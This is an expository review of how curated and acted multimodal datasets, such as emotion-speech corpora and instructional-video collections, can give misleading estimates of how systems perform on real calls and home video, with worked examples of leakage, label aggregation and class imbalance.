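# Do Curated Multimodal Datasets Give Misleading Evaluations of Systems for Real-World Use?

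## What a curated multimodal dataset is, and how its scores can mislead

Multimodal machine learning develops systems that take in more than one type of signal, such as speech with video, or a picture with a caption. Researchers compare these systems by their scores on shared datasets. People who want to use a system on phone calls, home video or social-media posts may have little besides these scores to judge it by, but the recordings in many of these datasets came from actors in a studio, or from a search that kept only the better videos.

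A modality is a type of signal, and the common ones are sound, text, still images and video. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, arranges modalities on a scale from raw to abstract. A microphone recording is near the raw end because it comes almost straight from a sensor, while the words that a person or a program extracts from it are more abstract. A transcript is therefore an interpretation of the sound, and a system that uses one as input inherits its mistakes.

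Fusion means combining the signals into one prediction. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives audio-visual speech recognition as a classic case, in which the system uses lip movements along with the sound to work out which words someone spoke. In early fusion, the developer joins the inputs and gives them to a single model. In late fusion, each modality has its own model, and a final step combines their outputs. Neither design guarantees that every signal affects the prediction.

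Developers adjust a model on a training set and then score it on a test set, whose examples the model should not have met before. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a benchmark as a prediction task, a dataset with those two parts, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. The score is an average over the test set. In their notation, the measured error of a model $f$ is

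$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $D_e$ is the test set, $x_i$ is one example (a clip, say), $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and that label. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is 1 minus this quantity.

That average is a fair estimate of the model's error on new data if the model does not depend on the test examples, the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Even then, "new data" means more data from the same source. A test set of studio recordings estimates performance on other studio recordings, and applying that estimate to phone calls requires an additional argument.

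### Controlled, curated and in-the-wild data

A controlled dataset consists of recordings made under conditions that researchers set. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, describe one that developers can use for emotion recognition. They hired 24 professional actors in Toronto and recorded them in a studio speaking two fixed sentences ("Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door") in eight emotional states, including neutral and calm.

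A curated dataset is one whose makers selected, filtered, edited or rebalanced the material before release, even if none of it was staged. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built *HowTo100M* from instructional videos that YouTube users had uploaded for their own reasons. They took 23,611 physical tasks from the how-to site WikiHow, searched YouTube for each, and kept at most the first 200 results. They then removed videos with fewer than 100 views, which they considered often poor or amateurish, leaving 1.22 million videos. The amateurish videos may have been the relevant ones for someone who wants a system to follow their own cooking through a phone camera.

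In-the-wild data is material, usually from the web, that people did not make for research. HowTo100M is both in-the-wild and curated, and so are many collections of social-media posts. MMSD, for example, pairs short texts with images and labels each pair as sarcastic or not. According to *MMSD2.0* (2023), which presents a corrected version, the sarcastic and non-sarcastic examples contained different numbers of hashtag words and emoji words, so a model could do well by counting hashtags. Such a cue is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task.

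Selection can also make a dataset easier without adding any such cue. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs central to the development of image recognition in the 2010s. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt compared it with a set of images they chose by caption alone. They argue that choosing images by looking at them, as ImageNet's makers did, favours stereotypical and overly simple pictures of each class.

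In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much such choices matter by building three new test sets from one pool of photographs. All three sets had correct labels, and in each set, on average, more than 70% of paid annotators had picked a photograph as an example of its class. Models still scored about 14 percentage points higher on the set with the most frequently picked photographs than on the set closest to ImageNet's own pick rate. That gap is about as large as the spread in accuracy among the main networks of the preceding years.

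### Three claims that one score may have to support

A vendor might report that its system scores 90% on an emotion dataset. A customer could take this as a claim about level (the system will get nine calls in ten right), ranking (it will beat a rival that scored 85%), or ability (it can detect emotion in the voice). A dataset can be misleading about one of these and still be sound on another.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a wider conclusion only with further assumptions, which researchers have to state and check. To infer from a score on one dataset how a system would score on another, they need evidence that scores stay similar when the source of the data or the exact task changes. To infer an ability, they also need an argument that the task, the examples and the scoring rule capture what the ability consists of, and measurement alone cannot supply that argument.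 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, similarly advises deciding what a score is supposed to mean, and for which population and purpose, before reading a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

In image recognition, accuracy has often changed substantially from one dataset to another, while the ranking of models has stayed fairly stable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that when researchers rebuilt several well-known test sets, accuracies fell substantially, but the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, with arbitrary classes and no human labelling, and trained nine model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same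 order. Because the researchers retrained each design on the new data, this result does not show that a finished model keeps its rank when a customer uses it on unfamiliar inputs. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their finding to scores read as measures of capability.

Rankings can also fail to carry over from a curated dataset to practical ones. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt adapted 19 ImageNet-trained models to six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as grading eye disease or identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On four of the six, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no gain. Among the stronger models, an extra point on ImageNet went with a gain of about 0.05 points or less on those four datasets. Earlier work had found consistent gains on datasets that, like ImageNet,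 came from the web, so rankings may seem stable partly because the datasets share an origin.

All of these studies used only still images. For systems that combine signals, Xue, Zhang and colleagues argue in *MULTIBENCH++* that routinely testing models on a few public datasets lets them overfit to those datasets' biases. This is more a plausible concern than a measured effect, and they give it as a reason for building a larger benchmark.

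A dataset can show that a system has an ability without showing how well it will perform in use, and the reverse is also possible. A sarcasm detector that counts hashtags may keep a respectable score on posts from the same platform, as long as people keep using hashtags in the same way, even if it can't relate text to pictures. In RAVDESS, every actor speaks the same two sentences in every emotion, so a system that correctly identifies the emotion from sound alone must be using the voice rather than the words. Its score is decent evidence that it can tell acted emotions apart by sound, but almost no evidence of its error rate on a complaints line.

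### Where a gap between two scores comes from

When a model does worse on a new test set than on the original, the drop can have several causes. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Written as the rise in error on the new set, their sum is

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'})$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ is the original test set and $S'$ is the new one. $D$ is everything the original collection process could have produced, and $D'$ is the same for the new set's process.

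The adaptivity gap, $L_D - L_S$, arises because developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on $S$, so some of its advantage may come from quirks of the examples in $S$. The distribution gap, $L_{D'} - L_D$, reflects a systematic difference between the two sources. The generalisation gap, $L_{S'} - L_{D'}$, comes from chance in which examples are sampled, and it shrinks as the new test set grows. With the 10,000 images in Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet set, this gap is at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. Multimodal datasets can be far smaller. MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset that Liang and colleagues include in their benchmark, has only 690 examples, and even testing on all of them would leave a margin of error of about three points for a system with 80% accuracy.

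A single model's drop cannot show how much comes from adaptivity and how much from distribution, because nobody can observe $L_D$ directly. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many models. If years of selection on the old test set had produced gains that didn't carry over to new data, later models should have improved less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The team attributed the drop of 11 to 14 points mainly to the distribution gap, though it could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new set by about the same amount.

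Scores can also be too high the first time a system is tested. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and labels that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. Its survey found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. In one common form, the same patients appear in both the training and test sets, though the paper makes a claim about new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan also count removing hard cases from a test set as leakage, and cite an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. An emotion dataset that keeps only the clips on which raters agree would run the same risk.

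Speaker overlap belongs to the adaptivity term if $D$ means speech from new people, and to the distribution term if $D$ means more speech from the same people. It is still worth naming separately because it has a simple remedy, which is to keep all of each speaker's data in the same set.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells software that labels a caller's emotion from voice and words. It developed the software on studio recordings and reports 90% accuracy. The developers drew their test clips at random from those recordings, so every test speaker also appears in the training data.

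They then split the data by speaker, retrain, and get 80%. Most of the ten-point difference is due to leakage, because the first model had learned how these particular people sound when they are angry. Some of it could come from training on fewer voices. The 90% would still be a reasonable figure for a product that serves only people whose voices it has already learned.

Next, an outside team hires new actors and repeats the whole recording procedure. The system scores 76%. This four-point drop combines the adaptivity gap with the effects of chance and small unintended differences in casting or direction. If the new sample has 500 clips, its margin of error is nearly four points, so the company should not conclude much from the drop.

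The system scores 60% on real calls, mainly because of the distribution gap. Callers are not acting, the line is noisy, the transcript has errors, and many calls express very little emotion. But the 60% is also hard to interpret. Nobody knows for certain what each caller felt, so some of the "errors" may be labelling mistakes. And if 60% of the calls are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" would get the same score.

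To estimate how accurate the software will be in use, the customer should start from the 60%. Comparing it with a rival requires the rival's result on the same calls, because a product that scored 85% in the studio test and 65% on the calls would be the better purchase. None of the four figures shows whether the software detects emotion in the voice. Testing that would require removing or altering the voice and checking whether the answers change.

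### The case for controlled data

Real calls are hard to label, so the main advantage of studio recordings is that they come with labels. If an actor is told to sound angry, the recording can be labelled "angry", although the label describes what the actor intended and not what the actor felt. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, could not calculate accuracy for their spontaneous voice clips, because for many of them nobody knew which emotion the speaker was expressing. They measured agreement between listeners instead. On average, 72% of listeners chose the most popular answer for intense clips, compared with 46% for mild ones.

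Control also lets a researcher change one thing at a time. RAVDESS holds the wording fixed, varies the intensity of the emotion, and comes in voice-only, face-only and combined versions, so others can repeat a comparison exactly. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on vocal expressions of positive emotion, notes that acted speech is less natural than spontaneous speech but allows more experimental control and more accurate acoustic measurement.

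Privacy is another reason to use actors. The RAVDESS actors gave written consent, and anyone can download the recordings. Juslin and colleagues identified 45 candidate datasets for their comparison of posed and spontaneous speech but ended up with 23, partly because copyright and privacy rules kept owners from sharing. They found reliable but few acoustic differences between the two, at least for single sentences in five European languages, and they think posed speech can be used if researchers first check it against spontaneous speech.

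### What each kind of evidence can establish

Records of how a dataset was made can show that it lacks noise, hard cases or ordinary users, but they do not measure how much this affects scores, which retests do. Splitting the data again so that no speaker appears in both the training and test sets measures leakage, and testing enough models on a newly drawn sample can reveal adaptive overfitting. Both retests use the same type of data as the original. A transfer test measures how far a model's performance falls on a dataset from a different source, but usually does not isolate which difference caused the drop. Observing real users comes closest to measuring performance in real-world use, but it covers only one product in one setting, and people may dispute the labels.

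Researchers need to change a system's inputs to support claims about its ability. If the system gives the same answers without the voice, it did not need the voice for those examples. A change in its answers is harder to interpret, because silence is an unusual input and may itself cause errors. Training experiments that change the data or the procedure and hold the rest constant can identify why a system came to rely on one signal. A redesigned benchmark can remove a known shortcut, such as the hashtag count, but only a test on real posts can show whether a better score carries over to them.

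## How emotion recordings were made, and what deployed systems receive

Papers that introduce emotion datasets usually describe the recording sessions in detail, and a few teams have described real customer calls almost as thoroughly. Comparing these descriptions shows which parts of a deployed system's job tests on the datasets leave out. Of six datasets that come up repeatedly in emotion research, three contain performances by hired actors (RAVDESS, CREMA-D and IEMOCAP), one contains television dialogue (MELD), and two contain YouTube videos of people talking to the camera (CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI).

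### Recording conditions in six datasets

RAVDESS is the most tightly controlled. Livingstone and Russo auditioned 58 actors and kept the 24 whose expressions got the highest ratings for accuracy, intensity and genuineness. They accepted only native English speakers with a neutral North American accent and no beard, facial piercing or other distinctive feature. In the studio the microphone was 20 cm from the actor and the camera 1.4 m away, and the lighting kept shadows off the face. Actors who needed glasses wore contact lenses.

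Actors took as long as they needed to get into the emotion and could repeat a line until they were satisfied, while operators in the next room gave feedback on ambiguous performances. The team then discarded takes with hand movements or wrong words and kept the two that best conveyed the emotion. The speech clips last between 3 and 5.5 seconds, according to *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*.

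*Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, by Cao, Cooper and colleagues, describes 7,442 clips from a broader cast of 91 actors from several ethnic backgrounds, who spoke 12 sentences in six emotions. They performed one sentence at three set intensities and the other 11 with no intensity specified.

IEMOCAP comes closer to conversation. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) describes how ten professional actors, in pairs of one man and one woman, performed scripted and spontaneous dialogues, mainly about romantic relationships. The recordings yielded 10,039 utterances, all transcribed by people.

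MELD takes its clips from the sitcom *Friends*, so its speakers are again professional actors delivering written lines on a set, often with audience laughter on the soundtrack. But it preserves the flow of conversation among several people. In one seven-line exchange that Dutta (2026) examines in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, the emotion changes throughout.

The videos in CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI are unstaged, but they show one person at a time, facing a camera and speaking without interruption, and the speakers chose to publish them. Both datasets also supply accurate transcripts.

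| Dataset | Speakers | Words | Setting and equipment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 actors, aged 21–33 | 2 fixed sentences | Studio; one microphone, one camera | Emotion requested from the actor |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors, aged 20–74 | 12 fixed sentences | Studio; one microphone, one camera | Requested emotion, and raters' choices |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, in pairs | Scripts and improvisation | Studio; two microphones, two cameras, eight motion-capture cameras | Raters' choices |
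| MELD | Sitcom cast | Scripted comedy | Television production | Raters' choices |
| CMU-MOSI | People in 93 YouTube videos | Their own opinions | Speaker's own surroundings and camera | Sentiment, from −3 to 3 |
| CMU-MOSEI | YouTube speakers, 23,453 segments | Their own opinions | Speaker's own surroundings and camera | Sentiment and emotion |

### What calls and video chats contain

*End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition* (Feng and Devillers, 2023) gives the most detailed account of real calls. Feng and Devillers obtained 5,548 recordings, totalling 375 hours, from a French business-travel call centre. The recordings ranged from a fifth of a second to 25 minutes. Most callers spoke French, but some spoke English or Spanish.

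The calls were sampled at 8 kHz, or 8,000 measurements of the sound per second, so the recordings contain no frequencies above 4 kHz. The RAVDESS recordings, sampled at 48 kHz, can contain frequencies up to 24 kHz. Customer and agent shared a single channel, so software had to separate their voices before anyone could rate the customer's emotion, and the separation sometimes failed. There were long silences while the agent looked something up. Some files contained only hold music or automatic messages, and others were so noisy that the raters could not hear the voice.

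The emotions differed too. Besides neutral, Feng and Devillers most often encountered impatience, worry, relief, stress, gratitude, anger, confusion and surprise. Of these, only anger and surprise are among the eight states in RAVDESS. When people call mainly to exchange information, changes in emotion can be hard to notice, and one caller may express a mixture of emotions. Feng and Devillers therefore abandoned categories and had their two raters move a joystick throughout each conversation to record how positive or negative the speaker sounded (valence) and how activated (arousal).

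The two raters' agreement about customers averaged 0.62 for valence and 0.52 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement. For valence, it ranged across conversations from 0.97 to −0.27. In the lowest-scoring conversation, the raters' valence ratings tended to move in opposite directions.

Even this labelled call data is curated. Feng and Devillers kept only French conversations, cut every silence longer than three seconds down to one second, and deleted files with too much noise or badly separated voices. They also ranked conversations by how much the pitch varied, because variable pitch often accompanies happiness and anger. By the time of publication they had labelled 469 conversations, about 8% of the original collection. They consider the selection representative, but a ranking that favours expressive voices makes this doubtful. Good results on these conversations also don't show that a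 system can handle unedited calls, which can include noise, long silences and hold music.

*Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (Parra-Gallego and Orozco-Arroyave, 2021) used 2,364 voicemails that customers of a Colombian call-centre company left after speaking to an agent. These too were recorded at 8 kHz, without control over the acoustics. Experts in service quality marked each speaker as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral, and the study left out the neutral group. Dissatisfied customers spoke for 34 seconds on average and satisfied ones for 16, so a program could tell the two groups apart fairly well from message length alone.

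Like travel agencies, emergency lines receive telephone audio from unfamiliar speakers. But emergency callers presumably express more fear and spend less time on neutral business, so the mix of emotions in travel agency calls is a poor guide to the mix in emergency calls.

Scripted recordings also contain less overlapping talk than real conversation. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, note that improvised recordings are harder to cut into utterances because they contain more overlap than scripted ones. Actors recording MSP-IMPROV, an improvised dataset, were asked to start again if their voices overlapped during a key sentence, whereas a system deployed on real calls also receives speech in which callers interrupt the agent.

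The closest documented material to video calls is the part of THAI-SER that Wongpithayadisai and colleagues recorded over Zoom. In 20 of their 100 sessions, pairs of actors joined from rooms the team did not control, using whatever cameras and microphones they had. The team chose this setting for its compression losses, lag and varied rooms. The speakers were still trained actors working with a director, so these sessions reproduce the technical conditions of a video call but not its emotional content.

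*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that make facial expressions difficult to recognize: extreme head positions, uneven light, motion blur, low resolution, and faces partly hidden by hair, glasses, masks or hands. RAVDESS excluded glasses and hand movements by design, and its lighting and camera position removed most of the other difficulties.

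A deployed system rarely gets an error-free transcript. In *Sentiment Word Aware Multimodal Refinement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with ASR Errors*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran speech recognition on the CMU-MOSI videos and found that one program had transcribed "upset" as "set", removing the only emotional word in the sentence. Li (2025) found in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* that such errors follow patterns tied to the type of word and the speaker's emotion.

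### Whose emotion the label describes

The emotions requested in RAVDESS and those raters perceived in IEMOCAP may differ from what the speaker felt. Georgiou and colleagues treat recognising a displayed expression and inferring a hidden state, such as felt emotion or pain, as different tasks.

The problem remains in real conversations. Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017), in *MSP-IMPROV*, cite the psychologist Klaus Scherer's argument that social rules govern which emotions people are willing to show. A furious customer who stays polite may sound neutral to every rater. A system that answers "neutral" will then be scored as correct, even though that answer is useless to a company trying to find unhappy customers.

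Requested and perceived emotion can also differ widely. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners who heard only the voices in CREMA-D picked the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, while guessing among six options would give about 17%. For RAVDESS speech, Livingstone and Russo found 58% for voices at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity, even though they counted "calm" and "neutral" as the same answer. When raters could also see the face, the figures were 77% and 83%. A system trained on requested emotions could learn how actors perform disgust and so outscore human listeners, yet still disagree with what most people hear.

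Raters judged each CREMA-D clip from the voice alone, from the face alone and from both together. Chou used the voice-only judgements and notes that many earlier speech studies used the combined ones or did not report which they used. With the combined judgements, a system that receives only audio is scored against people who also saw the face. Two published scores on CREMA-D may therefore not be comparable, because they may use different labels for the same clips.

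### Clips that drop out because raters disagree

Several people rate each clip, and researchers usually reduce their votes to one label. Under the majority rule, an emotion becomes the label only if it gets more than half the votes. Under the plurality rule, it needs only more votes than any other emotion. Researchers drop clips that fail the chosen rule. Chou gives the example of an IEMOCAP clip that two raters labelled frustration, two anger and one sadness. It fails both rules, although four of the five raters heard frustration or anger, which a call-centre manager would want to know about.

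By Chou's count, the majority rule discards 35.8% of the clips in CREMA-D and 31.4% in IEMOCAP, while the plurality rule discards 8.6% and 25.3%, respectively. Both rules also ignore minority votes on the clips they keep, so the majority rule leaves out about half of all individual ratings in each dataset. The majority rule discards fewer clips (9.2%) in MSP-IMPROV, where raters chose from only five options.

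Chou also measured how much harder the ambiguous clips are to classify, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of that emotion that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). One model, trained on CREMA-D clips with a majority label, scored 0.591 on test clips that also had one. It scored 0.381 on clips where one emotion had the most votes but no majority, and 0.532 on both groups together. Requiring a majority label for test clips therefore raised the same model's score by about 0.06.

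Part of the gap comes from less certain labels on the ambiguous clips rather than from harder speech. If 40% of raters heard anger and 30% heard disgust, a model that answers "disgust" is wrong by the plurality label but agrees with 30% of the raters. Any system would lose points on ambiguous clips for this reason. Software on a live phone line still has to give some output for callers who sound this ambiguous.

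The disagreements also carry useful information. Across 18 experiments on four datasets, Chou found that training on every clip, rather than only on majority-labelled clips, raised the average macro-F1 on plurality-labelled tests from 0.315 to 0.342. On majority-labelled tests the average barely changed, from 0.408 to 0.405, so a developer who tested only on clear clips would have seen no reason to include the ambiguous ones in training.

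Researchers often narrow IEMOCAP further by merging excitement with happiness and keeping only happy, sad, angry and neutral clips, which leaves 5,531 of the 10,039 utterances. This excludes frustration, among other emotions, so a high score on the four-class test does not show whether a system can recognise it. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues included frustration in THAI-SER because it matters in call centres.

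### Why a balanced test makes alarms look reliable

Acted datasets contain far more strong emotion than most conversations. RAVDESS has 1,440 voice-only speech clips, of which 192 are angry and 96 neutral. In the four-class version of IEMOCAP, 20% of clips are angry and 31% neutral. These proportions suit training, which requires many examples of each emotion, but they distort some of the evaluation figures customers care about.

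Take an invented anger detector with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of angry clips) and a specificity of 90% (it correctly leaves alone 90% of the others). If $p$ is the share of clips that are angry, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

In a test of 1,000 clips, half of them angry, the detector flags 400 of the 500 angry clips and 50 of the others. Its precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. If only 2% of the clips are angry, it flags 16 of the 20 angry ones and 98 of the other 980, so its precision falls to 16 out of 114, or 14%. The detector still distinguishes angry speech from other speech equally well, but a supervisor who responds to its alarms will find a calm customer about six times out of seven. For half the alarms to be correct when 2% of clips are angry, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.4%.

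Accuracy does not reveal the problem. It rises from 85% on the balanced test to nearly 90% on the realistic one because most clips in the realistic test are easy negatives. A program that never raised an alarm would reach 98% on that test.

Class balance can also change which system looks better. Suppose a second detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. On the balanced test, it scores below the first detector, with an accuracy of 79.5% against 85% and an F1 of 0.75 against 0.84. When 2% of clips are angry, the second detector finds 12 of the 20 angry clips and raises about 10 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.57 against 0.24. A company that relied on the balanced test would therefore buy the detector with ten times as many false alarms. It might still prefer that detector if missing an angry customer has serious consequences, but the balanced ranking does not show this trade-off.

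The 2% is an assumption, and the real share will differ between a complaints desk and a booking line. The calculation also assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the studio. Anger on calls is often milder than acted anger, in which case sensitivity would probably fall too. The effect of class balance is simple to correct, unlike a fall in sensitivity. If a developer reports sensitivity and specificity separately, each customer can work out the precision for their own mix of calls.

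### Why researchers still use actors

Recordings of natural speech also have an uneven mix of emotions, which their makers cannot choose. Busso and colleagues give the example of a dataset heavily skewed towards negative emotions, which came from a German television programme where couples discussed their problems. Actors, by contrast, can supply as many examples of a rare emotion as a study needs.

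The other main argument is that fixed wording stops the words from giving the emotion away. It also lets researchers combine the happy face from one take of a sentence with the angry voice from another, and see whether a viewer or a model relies on the face or the voice.

Critics reply that actors reading isolated sentences produce stereotyped emotion. Busso and colleagues largely agree, but blame the method more than the actors. For MSP-IMPROV they wrote 15 target sentences, such as "How can I not?", and four situations for each, one per emotion. Two actors improvised each situation, and one had to work in the target sentence word for word. Raters found these versions more natural than the same sentences read aloud. The ratings are good evidence that acted speech need not sound recited, but they don't show that improvised anger resembles real anger, such as that of someone who has missed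 a flight.

The same caution applies to every difference described so far, because a difference in recording conditions does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Some differences are easy to remove. Parra-Gallego and Orozco-Arroyave downsampled RAVDESS and IEMOCAP to 8 kHz to match their telephone recordings, and any developer can do the same with training data. Other differences may make emotion easier to recognize in real calls than in the test. The words in RAVDESS were chosen to give no clue to the speaker's emotion, whereas a caller may say outright that they are angry, and may repeat it over ten minutes.

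## How instructional videos were made, and what a task assistant sees

Researchers built instructional video datasets by searching YouTube for videos that people had already published to teach a task, so they didn't need to hire actors or use a studio. The videos in HowTo100M, YouCook2 and COIN, three widely used datasets of this kind, are finished, edited lessons. One hope behind this research is a task assistant that would use a wearable camera to watch someone cook or repair something and tell them what to do next.

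### How researchers collected the videos

Besides filtering HowTo100M videos by number of views, Miech and colleagues left out WikiHow categories such as relationships and finance, where tasks tend to be abstract. They kept only tasks whose main verb named a physical action, such as "make" or "build". Each search began with "how to". Videos had to have English subtitles with at least 100 words, which excludes most silent demonstrations.

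Miech and colleagues paired each line of these videos' subtitles, which often came from speech recognition, with the few seconds of video during which the speaker said it. This produced 136 million pairs of clip and text without anyone writing captions.

YouCook2 is smaller, and people labelled it by hand. Zhou, Xu and Corso (2017) describe the dataset in *Towards Automatic Learning of Procedures from Web Instructional Videos*. It has 2,000 cooking videos covering 89 recipes, with zooms, fast camera movement and scene changes. One annotator marked where each step began and ended and described it as an instruction, such as "grill the tomatoes in a pan", and a second annotator checked the result. Ohkawa, Yagi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exo2EgoDVC* that the videos switch between shots of the cook's face and body and close-ups of the hands, sometimes within seconds.

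*COIN* (2019) covers 180 tasks, such as changing a car tyre and replacing a light bulb. Its makers chose tasks whose videos already attracted many views. Six people with relevant experience, including a driver and an athlete, watched the videos and defined 778 steps. Three paid workers then labelled each video in turn, with the second and third correcting the previous worker's labels. The six experts did not perform the tasks on camera. In all three datasets, the demonstrator is whoever appeared in the uploaded video. No one tested the demonstrators' skill, but people presumably publish their successes more often than their failures.

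| Dataset | Videos | Average video | Text attached to each segment | Average segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | 1.22 million | 6.5 minutes | A line of subtitles | 4 seconds |
| YouCook2 | 2,000 | 5.3 minutes | An instruction written by an annotator | 20 seconds |
| COIN | 11,827 | 2.4 minutes | One of 778 step labels | 15 seconds |

Based on these averages and the number of steps, labelled steps fill just under half of the footage in YouCook2 and about 40% in COIN. The rest is background, such as introductions and chat. Bansal, Arora and Jawahar (2022) warn in *My View is the Best View* that a model can therefore score well on frame-by-frame measures by labelling every frame as background.

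YouCook2 has also shrunk, because researchers have to download the videos from YouTube themselves. *A Case Study on Combining ASR and Visual Features* (2019) reports that more than a quarter of the videos had disappeared by June 2018. *A Closer Look at Temporal Ordering in the Segmentation of Instructional Videos* (2022) reports that only 1,203 of the 1,790 videos in the official training and validation sets could still be downloaded, and it uses its own split. Two published YouCook2 scores may therefore come from different test videos.

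### How often the narration matches the picture

The videos in HowTo100M were selected by topic, search rank and view count, but this did not make the text accurate, and the speech often doesn't match the picture. Some researchers call the dataset uncurated, as in the title of *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (2019), because no one corrected the narration.

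Miech and colleagues checked both the topic and the pairing. Of 100 randomly chosen videos, 71% were instructional, 12% were video diaries and 7% were product reviews or advertisements. The team kept the non-instructional videos because speakers in them often name objects that are on screen. *ShowHowTo* (2024) later used a language model to classify the whole collection from transcript excerpts, and the model labelled 68.4% of the videos instructional. In a hand-labelled sample, it had wrongly rejected 12% of instructional videos and wrongly accepted 5% of the others. Correcting for those errors gives about 76%, which is consistent with the original 71% because a sample of 100 videos has a margin of error of about nine points.

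To see how well clips matched their captions, Miech and colleagues examined 400 clip-caption pairs. In 51% of them, at least one object or action mentioned in the caption was visible in the clip. This is a lenient test, since a clip passes if the speaker mentions a bowl and a bowl is on the table. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) cites the same check to claim that about half of how-to clips do not show what the speaker is narrating. That claim is stronger than the check supports, and its figure is not a second measurement.

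Stricter measurements gave lower figures. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, annotated 80 HowTo100M videos, about ten hours in total. Only 30% of the spoken sentences matched anything shown in the video, and only 15% matched what was on screen as the person spoke. *DenseStep2M* (2026) reports a smaller check of 408 sentences from ten videos, with figures of 21.3% and 15.2%. The two checks differ mainly on how many sentences matched anything in the video, and ten videos are too few to settle that.

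Much of the mismatch between narration and video comes from ordinary speech. Presenters greet their viewers, praise the smell of a dish or describe an alternative method they don't demonstrate. They may also explain a step before or after doing it. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a presenter who says "select the correct program" but doesn't show it, since the words are clear enough.

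Researchers have tried to fix the text. In *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rewrite the transcripts of about 370,000 videos as short steps, then trained a second model to find when each step happens. The steps in DenseStep2M, also generated automatically, are a large improvement, but in the ten-video check only 62% matched the video and only 56% had accurate timing.

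This noise affects training more directly than it affects scores, because researchers usually test on datasets such as YouCook2 and COIN, in which people marked the steps. Models can still learn from noisy data. Miech and colleagues' model, trained on the raw pairs, beat earlier systems on YouCook2, and their attempts to pick out the correct pairs automatically did not improve results. But the noise does some harm, since Han and colleagues got better action recognition by training on realigned narration.

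### What a worn camera records at home

A task assistant would often rely on egocentric video, filmed by a camera on the user's head or glasses, so the view shifts whenever the user looks around. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes typical recordings as long and unscripted, with the hands and the objects they hold near the centre of the picture but often partly hidden by each other or by other objects.

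The worn camera also has advantages. Bansal and colleagues argue that objects in third-person video are often small or blocked by the person's body, whereas a head camera shows them clearly. They tested their method for finding a task's steps on the same cooking sessions filmed by one worn camera and four fixed ones, and its F1 was on average 2.7% higher with the worn camera. So a change of viewpoint need not make a task harder, provided the developer trains the system on that viewpoint.

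The loss of narration may matter more. People cooking alone have little reason to describe what they are doing, and *Efficient Pre-training for Localized Instruction Generation of Videos* (2023) lists egocentric video among the kinds that lack transcribed speech. A system that relies on transcripts to do well on narrated videos would have only the picture to work from.

The order of events is also less predictable. Bansal and colleagues found that people making the same turkey sandwich did the steps in different orders, and their method has to allow for missing steps, extra steps and unrelated actions. A home cook may pick up the wrong tool or stop to answer the door. The step labels in YouCook2 and COIN describe what a demonstrator did but not whether it was a mistake, so a good score on them is not evidence that a system would notice a mistake.

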